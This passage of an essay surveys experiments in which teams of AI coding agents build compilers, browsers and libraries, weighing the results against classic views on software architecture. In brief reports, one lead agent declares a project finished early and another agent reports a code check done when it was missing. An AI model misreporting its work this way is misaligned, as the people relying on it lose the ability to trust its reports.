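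The first version of Mozilla was badly tangled. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin mapped its dependencies and those of Linux for *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), and found Linux more modular. After a redesign by the team at Netscape, Mozilla was much more modular than before, and more modular than Linux.

This result counts against the idea that openness and constant correction are enough, because Mozilla became modular after people deliberately restructured it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the redesign came soon after the release and nobody knows what volunteers would have done with a few more years. The researchers also measured dependencies between files, and a program can do well on that measure even if its commands follow inconsistent ideas.

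### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried something close to a pure bazaar with AI agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

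There was no orchestrator, and the agents sent each other no messages. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, mostly on whatever problem seemed most obvious next. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file with the task's name into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' latest changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them. Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini had the agents keep progress notes alongside the code.

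This worked while there were many failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect one huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, a long-established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the agent could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents working on different files now found different bugs. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately, and Carlini needed another technique to find them.

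Using GCC made it possible to split one big task into many small ones, but only because a correct compiler for the same language already existed. People building a new kind of program have no finished version to swap in piece by piece.

The agents had little room to invent a new architecture. Carlini asked for a compiler that was compatible with GCC, used no outside libraries and could produce code for several kinds of processor. Carlini also required the compiler to use a standard internal representation that makes programs easier to optimise, but left the details of the design to the agents. Engineers have known for decades how to divide a compiler into stages, and the model's training data surely contained many examples. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*,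 Lattner likened the compiler to a competent textbook implementation and concluded that design becomes more important as AI automates the rest.

Carlini also assigned two agents to improve the quality of the program as a whole, though neither had authority over the rest of the team. One criticised the design as an experienced programmer would and restructured the code. The other looked for functions that several agents had written separately and combined them.

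Carlini reports that new features and repairs often broke working code, even after he added stricter automatic checks. The agents never made a small enough version of one component that Linux needs in order to start on x86 processors. Theirs was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Even with every optimisation switched on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. The frequent breakages may mean that the design had become hard to change safely. But a single agent might have had the same trouble with 100,000 lines of code, and much stronger models have appeared since.

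### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had less success with agents of equal standing. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted a swarm of agents to build a web browser, later named FastRender. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first attempt in which the agents recorded their tasks in one shared file, which each had to lock before changing. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

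Lin then removed the lock, so an update failed only if another agent had just changed the file. This was sturdier, but the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work.

Carlini's agents also had equal standing, and they got much further. One likely reason is that the tests divided the compiler into pieces for them, while Lin's agents had to find the pieces themselves. This is only a guess, because the two projects also used different models and different ways of claiming tasks. But Carlini's agents got stuck as soon as the tests stopped dividing the work, which fits this explanation.

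Lin's next designs added roles. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up post, describes several of them. In one, a planner decided everything in advance, and the system was too rigid to react to what the workers discovered. In another, a single lead agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged. It had too much to do, so it began stopping at random, doing the workers' jobs itself and declaring the project finished early.

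In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker has information only about its own task, and reports its results and concerns to the planner that assigned the task. This system ran for a week without human intervention. It wrote over a million lines of code, and made about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour at its peak.

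The tree of planners looks much like Brooks's master architect with an architect for each part. But Lin removed the "integrator", an agent that checked all the work before it was merged, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, since one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. The error rate then stayed low and steady because other agents soon repaired the errors. This is good evidence for the bazaar's constant correction, but Lin's examples are typos and changed function calls, most of which the compiler can report.

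At 1,000 commits an hour, about 500 other changes are committed while an agent spends half an hour on its own. The agent can read all the code but can't keep up with that many changes, so it has to rely on the planners to have kept the tasks separate. In an interview with Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin reported few merge conflicts and credited the way the system divided the work. But as the price example showed, two changes can merge cleanly and still contradict each other.

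Public standards defined most of what the browser had to do. Lin put the official specifications for web pages into the project, and comments in the code refer to them. The agents could also compare screenshots of their results with correct ones. R&D World points out that the browser, supposedly built "from scratch", used parts of Mozilla's Servo engine, the Taffy page-layout library and the QuickJS JavaScript engine. One agent had brought in QuickJS to avoid waiting for the agents writing the project's own engine.

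The standards specify how a page should look and behave, which is close to what Brooks meant by architecture. They specify much less about how to organise a browser internally, and the agents did worse at this. According to Lin, they first settled on an architecture that was "unfit to evolve into a full browser". Lin blames the original instructions, under which the agents built a browser without JavaScript. JavaScript can change a page after it has loaded, so a browser that draws each page once may need a very different structure from one that runs JavaScript. A good architect would probably have asked whether the browser would later need to support it.

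A later run reorganised the program into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken at first, but within a few days the agents were converging on a working version. Lin does not say whether a person or a planner chose the new structure. Either way, reorganising the whole program improved its structure, as it did for Mozilla.

### Copies of existing products, and agents that write their own rules

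A copy of *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* lists other large builds that Cursor ran in the same period: a Windows 7 emulator (1.2 million lines), an Excel clone (1.6 million lines) and a tool that helps code editors understand Java (550,000 lines). For the first two, the agents were imitating a product whose behaviour anyone could look up. Cursor's agents also spent three weeks replacing the library behind the company's own user interface, where the old version showed what the new one had to do.

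More recently, *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of eight agents that could make rules for themselves while building or extending ten programs. When a problem kept recurring, such as one agent changing an interface while another went on using the old version, an agent could propose a rule against it. If the proposal passed validation and approval, the software around the agents enforced the rule. These teams fully met 19.8% of the groups of requirements, against 14.1% for similar teams that couldn't make such rules.

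The rules also helped new agents working on a new product. These agents passed 25.4% of the tests of their program's behaviour without inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the old team's rules, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. So agents can work out some order themselves and pass it on. But in the 60 runs for which Du and colleagues counted the rules, 87% of those in lasting use governed how the team worked, covering reviewing and merging, preparing releases, or the evidence a change needs. The researchers had supplied the requirements, along with a starting skeleton or an existing program.

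### Whether divided work has produced a new architecture

| Project | Who decided what fitted the whole | What the design followed |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Torvalds | Unix |
| Fetchmail | Raymond | An older mail program |
| Mozilla redesign | A team at Netscape | The existing browser |
| C compiler | Carlini at the start, later partly a reviewing agent | The C language, GCC and textbook compilers |
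| FastRender | Lin's instructions and the root planner | Web standards and existing libraries |
| RELIC's teams | The teams, for their working rules | The researchers' requirements and starting code |

None of these projects shows a new architecture arising from divided work alone. Fetchmail comes closest among the human projects, since an outsider's idea changed its purpose, but one person recognised the idea's value and rebuilt the program around it. Among the agent projects, the internal structure of the first FastRender was probably the least shaped by any person or standard, and it had to be replaced.

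These cases don't prove that agents can't keep a design coherent without a chief designer. People choose browsers and compilers for these experiments largely because a standard or an older program makes the result easy to check, so the agents had little need to invent anything. Human designers copy a lot too, and Torvalds did very well by copying Unix. Many business programs closely resemble existing ones, and for those a team of agents may only need to follow a good example. A fairer test would give agents of equal standing a job with no standard to follow and no finished program to imitate. The researchers would then ask for changes that nobody had mentioned at the start, and count how many parts of the program each change affected.

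## Whether specifications and messages can replace knowing the whole design

Workers who can't copy an existing program need another way to learn what the rest of the design requires of them. Parnas proposed written interfaces, while Brooks and Naur expected something to be lost in writing the design down. Researchers can now study this dispute much more easily by giving the same job to hundreds of pairs of AI agents and varying only what each agent knows.

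### How much a fuller specification helps

*The Specification Gap* describes an experiment with 51 small Python classes. A class bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. For each class, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half the methods without seeing the other half, and a script joined the halves and ran the tests. The most detailed specification explained each method, gave examples and named the data structures. For example, a method for posting a job had to "add to the job_listings list". The least detailed specification gave little more than the methods' names and inputs.

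With the fullest specification, the pairs' code passed 58% of the tests on average, compared with 89% for a single copy writing the whole class. With the barest, the pairs passed 25% and the single copy 56%. The fuller specification helped the pairs a great deal, but they were still about 30 percentage points behind the single copy.

Part of that gap arose because only the single copy could see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data. When everyone could see it and had the fullest specification, the pairs passed 71% and the single copy 88%. To imitate the different habits of real programmers, one member of each pair was told always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which find items by a key. The paper attributes the remaining gap to working independently in general, but every pair had these conflicting instructions, which may explain much of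 it.

In another experiment, a further agent combined two halves that the pair had written from the barest specification. The merged code passed 53% of the tests when the agent had only that specification and 89% when it had the fullest one, which matched the single copy's score. Adding a list of the clashes between the halves made no difference with the barest specification and reduced the score to 82% with the fullest. So a document can convey the whole design of a small class. But the merging agent had read the whole document and could rewrite any method, so it acted as Brooks's one mind. The experiment doesn't show that several workers can each manage with only part of the document.

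### Two requests that meet in the same code

Mediratta and colleagues, who devised the Ansible example, collected 155 such pairs of requests for 11 open-source projects in a benchmark called ParallACT. One request in each pair comes from an existing set of programming tasks. The researchers, or an AI model working from their examples, wrote the other to read like an unrelated request from another developer.

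In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash, although one solution can satisfy both. The researchers checked that a correct solution to each request existed, that a mechanical merge of the two solutions failed, and that a reconciled version worked. The agents succeed if their combined program passes the tests for both requests. In the 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together, and they are checked with a single integration test that neither piece passes alone. When agents have worked separately, the researchers try three ways of merging their code, including an AI model that resolves conflicts, and count a success if any of them works.

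One contradictory task involves the Ansible function that checks variable names. Claude Opus 4.8 could solve it with two agents that each had one request, as long as the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. The model failed every time the two agents worked simultaneously, even when each had read the other's request and they could exchange messages.

One of the complementary tasks concerns Vuls, a program that checks devices for known security weaknesses. Vuls turns a device's description into standard names for its hardware and software, then looks these up in databases. One request was to recognise FortiSwitch devices, so that the label `FS_108E` would produce the hardware name `fortiswitch-108e`. The other was to choose the software names according to the hardware, so that these devices would get `fortiswitch` and `fortiswitch_firmware` instead of `fortios`, which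 Vuls had been using.

The code for the second request needs the hardware name that the code for the first request produces. The researchers' own solutions edit different lines and work together once Git merges them. But the agent with the second request didn't know the other agent was adding the hardware name, so it built one itself from another part of the device's description. The two agents had written overlapping code for the same purpose, and no way of merging it passed the test.

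The pair succeeded in every arrangement where the agents knew about each other. The second agent probably needed only one more sentence in its brief, saying that another worker would supply the hardware name and in what form. Parnas's written interface should work well in cases like this.

### Messages, hand-offs and tests

Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. They also ran three open-weight models in both Claude Code and Codex on all 155 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with an average over the six combinations of open-weight model and coding tool.

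| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Orchestrator with a subagent for each request | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| One agent after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Aware of each other, no messages | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
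| Free messaging | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Synchronised messaging | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Messaging, and each agent has both requests | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| One agent with both requests and the tests | 98 | 100 | 96 | 97 |
| Two unaware agents, each with its own tests | 38 | – | 32 | – |

Two unaware agents using Opus solved about a quarter as many contradictory tasks as one agent with both requests. Agents that could exchange messages recovered a little of the difference, more clearly on complementary tasks. In the synchronised version, agents were supposed to announce each change and agree on it with the other agent before continuing. Opus agents did best with messaging when each had its own inbox, solving 32% of contradictory and 77% of complementary tasks. On the contradictory tasks, this arrangement cost 2.2 times as much as a single agent.

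In the runs with Opus, 88% of the agents' conversations about contradictory tasks dealt with the disputed code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21 to 23% of messages before making their first edit. Some pairs of agents agreed on a correct design but still failed to produce code that would merge, because they used different variable names or quotation marks, or because each left the merging to the other.

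Giving each agent the other's request helped much more than messages alone. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents decided which of them would be responsible for the disputed code. Runs with such a decision passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew. Much of the improvement therefore came from undoing the original division of work. The agents had in effect arrived at Parnas's rule that one worker should be responsible for each module.

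In an even simpler arrangement that worked about as well, the second agent started from the first agent's finished code without seeing the first request. This cost about the same as having both agents work at once, and for the open-weight models it nearly matched one agent given both requests. Finished code can evidently replace part of a shared plan, because it contains every decision the first agent made, including those nobody would have thought to put in a brief.

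But finished code doesn't show the reasons for those decisions. On contradictory tasks, the second agent deleted at least half of the first agent's new lines in 23% of hand-offs. Across the arrangements in which agents took turns, showing them who had made the earlier edits doubled the rate of such deletions, from 15% to 30%. Judging by the logs, agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request. Naur would have expected this from programmers who had the code but not the theory behind it. It is weak evidence that the theory can't be written down, though, because nobody had told the second agent what the first had been asked to do.

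The results with tests are the clearest sign that correct parts don't guarantee a working program. When Opus agents could run the tests for their own requests, each side passed them on 98% of contradictory tasks, but the combined program passed on only 38%. The researchers read every failed Opus run with one agent or with two working at once. In 92% of the single agent's failures, the code didn't do what the tests required. In 58% of the two-agent failures on contradictory tasks, the two versions each worked alone but couldn't be merged. In 53% of the two-agent failures on complementary tasks, the code merged cleanly but didn't work because the agents had chosen different names, inputs or data formats.

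### What ParallACT says about a planned division

Nobody planned the division of work in ParallACT, since the requests represent separate people who want different things. Parnas would not have given two workers conflicting changes to the same function. The low scores on contradictory tasks show what happens when nobody decides the architecture, and they aren't evidence against dividing a program along well-chosen boundaries.

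The orchestrator is the closest thing in the benchmark to an architect with workers. It received both requests and had to assign each one to a subagent without writing any code itself. With Opus, it solved two fewer contradictory tasks and three fewer complementary ones than a single agent doing all the work, and chance could easily explain differences that small. All six open-weight combinations did worse with an orchestrator, by 13 or 14 points on average. Delegation may therefore reduce performance less when the model is better at writing and following briefs. But two requests fit easily into one context window, and an architect for a large program would have far more to keep in mind and explain.

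### Promises that a partner can't check

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that knew from the start that they were partners. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature to their own copy of the code. The features are compatible but usually affect the same lines. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. These models are more than a year old, but ParallACT found a similar gap with newer ones.

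Messages in CooperBench appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt, so agents could not miss them by forgetting to check. Four of the five models had fewer merge conflicts when they could send messages, yet none had a significantly higher success rate. Pairs had merge conflicts in 29% of runs when the first message contained a plan and in 52% when it didn't.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents were better at agreeing on where to edit than on what the code should do. One pair carefully divided the line numbers but never discussed which values their code should use. Their changes fitted into the same file, but the combined program failed.

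The researchers read 50 failed runs closely to find the main cause of each. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, and in 26%, the agents failed to exchange information they needed. In one case of a broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104, at the start of a function, and later reported that it had finished. Its partner relied on that report, but the check was missing from the merged program.

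The partner could not have looked, because each agent worked in a separate copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should send the exact first line of a function, or agree on exactly where new code will go, instead of only describing their intentions. Such a message is a small written interface that the partner can build on and anyone can compare with the merged code. It would help with broken promises, but not with a decision that neither agent thought to mention.

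In a small trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Poor coordination may not explain the whole decline. The benchmark's design suggests that each new agent also brought a new feature, which would have given larger teams more to get right.

### When a main agent plans the division

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied main agents that divide a whole job themselves, using the coding products Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. They ran each product on 354 tasks twice, once free to use subagents and once without them, for a total of 2,124 runs. They read all 1,062 runs that allowed subagents and found 804 cases of poor coordination in 650 of them.

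| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files without coordinating | 213 |
| The main agent used up its time or budget on too many subagents | 154 |
| A subagent was stopped before it had finished | 128 |
| The main agent left a requirement out of a subagent's brief | 23 |
| No agent was responsible for a necessary piece of work | 16 |
| Subagents had no agreed interface between related parts | 5 |

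In one of the five cases without an agreed interface, Kimi Code was rebuilding a Python library for handling files. One subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a whole number, but the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed inputs that the functions did not accept. The first combined run produced nine failures, which the main agent had to resolve.

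The missing requirements could be just as small. The instructions for another library said that users must be able to import certain information about the package. The main agent didn't tell the responsible subagent to add this information to the list of importable items, and the subagent returned the file unchanged. The final program still passed every test. In a third project, five subagents worked on the supporting parts, but nobody was responsible for the core module. It was never written, and the program passed no tests.

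These counts are fairly favorable to Parnas. A main agent that plans the whole division seems to describe the interfaces well enough most of the time, and many of the more common problems concern scheduling. In one run, Kimi Code wrote the shared code for a program that processes biological sequences, then gave 20 subagents the shared interface and separate files for the program's 22 commands. It assumed that the subagents had two hours, but the limit for the whole task was 40 minutes. Time ran out while it waited for them, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

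But the counts probably understate design problems. Most of the longer tasks were to write a new version of existing software, so the main agent didn't have to invent much of the architecture. Runs that ended early never reached the stage where somebody would notice mismatched parts. The most common problem, agents overwriting each other's files, is also partly a design problem, because those agents often have no clear boundary between their responsibilities.

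Li and colleagues also examined 131 comparisons in which subagents had helped. In some, the subagents had checked the main agent's assumptions or tried a different solution, and in others they had worked on clearly separate parts. For example, when Kimi Code rebuilt a tool that extracts text from web pages, its main agent wrote the core algorithm itself and gave supporting files and checks to eight subagents, an arrangement close to Mills's surgical team. Kimi Code finished in 468 seconds, compared with 734 without subagents, and both versions passed every test.

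### What agents gain and lose by taking turns

One way to use finished code as a guide is to make agents take turns whenever their work might clash. Nikolaev (2026) tested a system that does this in *Claim Plane*. Each agent's plan lists the parts of the code the agent will change. A program that uses fixed rules, not an AI's judgement, compares the plans and lets agents work at the same time only if it finds no unresolved overlap.

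The trial used 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, half of which the benchmark had marked as likely to conflict. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted each pair three times under each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Both features worked | Agents had to take turns |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 23.3% | 0% |
| Strict version of Claim Plane | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Flexible version of Claim Plane | 22.2% | 40.0% |
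| Always taking turns | 50.0% | 100% |

On the pairs marked as conflicts, the strict version raised success from 6.7% to 60%. On the other pairs, it did not change the success rate but still made the agents take turns in 93% of runs. It eliminated almost all the parallel work and did no better than a simple queue. Nikolaev estimates that it would take 188 seconds per pair, compared with 181 for the queue and 134 for uncontrolled work.

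In the flexible version, a plan could list changes an agent might need without reserving that code until the agent tried to change it. This kept far more of the work parallel, but the system stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something outside its plan. In 45 of those runs, the plan had named the right file but not the right part of it. The planning model could predict roughly where the work would happen, but the agents found out the details only by doing it, and Brooks thought much the same about specifications.

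Nikolaev proposes a less abrupt system as the next step, one that would let the agent ask for a change to its plan. The trial is also small, with 30 pairs that come from only seven original tasks in three Python projects. In addition, the researcher gave the agents hints about where to find the relevant code.

In Nikolaev's earlier description of the system, an agent can declare that its work relies on something another agent is responsible for, and the system marks that work as out of date if that thing changes. This could have prevented the wrong price in the shop program, but only if a worker had already realised that a new way to change prices depended on how the program stored them.

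### Ten minutes per programmer

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an extreme form of divided work among people. In an experiment that the research organisation Ought ran from September to November 2018, each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed the code and notes to somebody new. The organisers wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces that each make sense without the rest. Several proposals for safe AI depend on this being possible, including the idea of giving AI systems only short tasks.

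The teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled sometimes receiving a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The player made the most progress when an earlier participant had identified a self-contained job. In a problem about prime numbers, one such job was writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could do without understanding the full problem. Finding a bug was much harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

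The prime test is a good example of a module in Parnas's sense. But a player had to understand the problem well enough to see that the solution needed a prime test, and ten minutes often wasn't long enough for that. The time limit matters less for AI agents, which can read ten pages in seconds. The difficulty of finding bugs may be more relevant to them, because it came from how the parts affected each other as well as from reading time.

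One of the organisers thought the experiment allowed few general conclusions. The groups found the problems hard, and nobody could tell whether this was due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay also had no architect, and the results might have been much better if an experienced programmer had divided each problem beforehand.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

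None of these studies compares a carefully written division with a single holder of the design on a program that is large enough to need dividing. To do so, researchers could ask one agent to design a large program of an unfamiliar kind and write a full interface for every module. They could then copy that agent, including its entire conversation, so that three groups start from exactly the same architecture:

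- In the first group, the agent that made the design builds the whole program.
- In the second, separate agents build the modules from the written interfaces, and the designer is no longer available.
- In the third, separate agents build the modules, but the designer answers their questions and reviews their work.

All three groups would have the same budget. After the groups finished, the researchers would ask for a series of changes that nobody had mentioned before. Some would fall inside one module, and others would cross several, like the page numbers in the keyword index. The researchers would count how many modules each change affected and how often it broke something that used to work. They would also check whether the agents used what the program already offered or, like Naur's group B, added patches that ignored it.

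If Parnas is right, the second group should do about as well as the others on changes that stay inside a module. If Naur is right, the second group should fall further behind with every change, while the third keeps up. If the third group also falls behind the first, that would favour Brooks's stronger view that designing and building suffer when several minds share them.

The first group would need monitoring, because a single agent might outgrow its context window on a program this large. It would then depend on its own notes, and the comparison would no longer be between knowing the design and reading about it. The relay player described something similar, saying the game felt like returning to one's own project after a break and having to work out what the notes meant.

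## Whether several agents build a better program than one

The nearest thing to such an experiment so far is *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), which compares single agents and teams on whole programs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did the same jobs first as a single agent and then with an extra sentence in the prompt that let the main agent launch up to 20 subagents. The main agent decided how many to use and what work to give them.

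### Hidden tests and a reference program

The jobs came from two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, an agent gets a written specification of a Python library and has to write the library. In ProgramBench, it gets a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, called the reference program. The agent can run the reference program on any input but can't see its source code, and it has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

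Both benchmarks score a program by the percentage of hidden tests it passes. The agent never sees these tests, so it has to judge for itself when the program is finished. Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. They also scored copies of the unfinished programs every five minutes, which let them compare the two arrangements after equal time and after equal spending. The comparison at equal spending matters because a team could otherwise score higher just by spending more.

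As with the C compiler and the browser, somebody had already decided what each of these programs should do. The results are therefore better evidence about dividing the work of building a program than about dividing the work of deciding what it should do.

### A small gain at several times the cost

| Benchmark and model | Score of one agent | Score with subagents | Cost with subagents, relative to one agent |
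|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Subagents raised the average score by about 1 to 5 points. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, on which a single agent scored 13.0% and the team scored 87.7%. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the result of any one task is weak evidence of which arrangement is better.

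At equal cost, the team of agents had no advantage. After spending $3 on ProgramBench, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent averaged 67.6%, while the team did not yet have a working program. Teams that used a cheaper model for the subagents scored lower than the single agent and still cost more.

The team led early on NL2Repo, scoring 47.2% after five minutes against 16.9% for the single agent. NL2Repo's hidden tests check each module separately. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The teams wrote that file later than the single agents did.

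A smaller trial with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the average score fell from 94.4% to 90.5% with subagents, almost entirely because of one task.

Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks. On 16 of these, the average gain was 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents add less as single agents improve.

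Five of the 16 tasks account for most of this decline, however. Four of them produced 60% of the total gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent did well on all four. On the fifth, one GPT-6.1 Sol subagent wrote a module that delayed every client call by 30 seconds, and the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent. On the other 11 tasks, the average gain rose from 3.4 points with the oldest model to 5.6 with the newest. Little can be concluded from tasks selected after seeing the results, but a different set of hard tasks could easily have shown no decline.

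### More checking

Lyu and colleagues propose three reasons why subagents help on hard tasks: they do more checking, they start with a fresh conversation, and they write more modular code.

The evidence that subagents help by checking is strongest with GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent usually stopped as soon as its own checks passed, and those checks could be very narrow. When it rebuilt Skeema, a tool for managing databases, its tests never connected to a database. Subagents supplied the missing checks by running the reference program and reporting how it behaved, and they did almost nothing else. In ten runs on hard tasks, the main agent started 151 subagents, and none of them wrote any of the final program.

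The gain in those runs therefore didn't come from dividing the work of building the program. A single agent achieved most of the same gain when told, in one sentence, to try out the reference program's whole interface before writing any code. This instruction raised the average score on the hard tasks by 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 for subagents. It added 50% to the cost, while subagents added 275%. On one task, the single agent scored 47% without the instruction and 75% with it, and the team scored 77%. The instruction also made the agent work longer, and the extra time may have helped as much as the advice itself.

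With the later models, the sentence made little difference. GPT-6.1 Sol worked alone for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its subagents also had a different role, writing between 42% and 72% of the final code on the four tasks for which the researchers report this. These newer runs are a better test of dividing construction among agents, and the median gain from subagents across all 16 hard tasks was 3.1 points.

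### A fresh conversation

The researchers then told agents to continue whenever they stopped, so that none could finish early. They chose three hard programs: delta, which displays the differences between two versions of a file; lightningcss, which shrinks web page style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. Single agents could work for up to 20 hours and teams usually for four, since teams spend money much faster. The researchers also told the main agent in each of these teams to use subagents aggressively and to give each one its own module.

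After 8 to 12 hours, the single agents were making slow progress. The researchers then compared resuming the old conversations with giving the agents' code to a new session that had an empty conversation, and starting another such session every three hours. The new sessions were ahead after one hour in all six comparisons, but only one comparison still showed a clear difference at the end.

In that comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding delta. The old session's notes listed one unfinished item, the colouring of program code, and the session spent 52 of its next 55 comparisons with the reference program on it. Only one of the 173 failing hidden tests concerned that feature, and after an hour the session passed no more tests than before. Two new sessions read the notes and the manual, tried many features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests in the same time.

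This counts against the idea that whoever has worked on a design longest should be in charge of it. The old session had the most experience of the program but was worse than the new sessions at noticing what the program lacked. The result doesn't favour dividing the design, though, because each new session was a single agent with access to all the code. When the researchers gave the same code to a new team, the team improved the program sooner than the new single sessions did, but at equal cost the improvement was no larger.

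### One file or 22

The single agent and the team also structured their code very differently. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file. The team wrote 22 files, and the largest held 12% of the lines. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent wrote five files but kept 89% of its code in one of them, while the team wrote 27.

Lyu and colleagues compared the code from the long runs with the original programs' source code. The table gives the median across the three tasks at equal cost. A function's complexity is one plus its number of branches, the points where the code can take one path or another.

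| | Original program | One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | Team, GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent, GPT-6.1 Sol | Team, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 99 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 26 |
| Lines of code | 27,030 | 4,193 | 11,418 | 8,341 | 16,130 |
| Functions | 1,671 | 113 | 443 | 331 | 616 |
| Average lines per function | 18 | 33 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| Average complexity per function | 4.5 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 13.2 |

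The teams wrote more files and shorter, simpler functions, which made their code more like the original programmers' code. Newer single agents have moved in the same direction without subagents, but all the agents still wrote far more complex functions than the programmers did.

More files don't necessarily mean a better design. In the original delta, 49 of the 76 files depend on each other in one large group that contains 83% of the code, much like the group in the early Mozilla browser. The team's files formed layers with few or no circular dependencies. By that measure, the team's structure was cleaner than the original's, although its program did somewhat less.

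It is also unclear how much the structure affected the score. Delta was the only program on which the team finished clearly ahead at equal cost with both models, and the single agents kept nearly all their code for it in one file. At $260 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team scored 84.0% and the single agent 75.2%. On lightningcss and solar, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent divided its code into modules, and the team finished only slightly ahead on one and behind on the other. But a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote lightningcss as one file and still scored about as well as the team.

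The team on delta had instructions to split the work into modules, so the researchers gave the same instructions to a single agent without subagents. It averaged 57.6% after four hours, compared with 54.1% without the instructions and 67.9% for the teams. The instructions therefore explain at most a quarter of the team's lead. Results from Opus 5.5 are another reason to doubt that modular design explains the advantage of teams. Opus 5.5 typically divides a program into about 15 files when working alone, yet subagents still raised its score on solar from 81.3% to 91.5% in long runs.

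Lyu and colleagues interpret their results cautiously. Most of their comparisons have one to three runs per arrangement, and they treat the equal-cost result on delta as a case study. They varied checking and fresh conversations directly, but only observed that modular code and higher scores sometimes occurred together. They chose the three programs for the long runs instead of drawing them at random, so the results can't show how common these effects are.

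### Broken connections and missing ones

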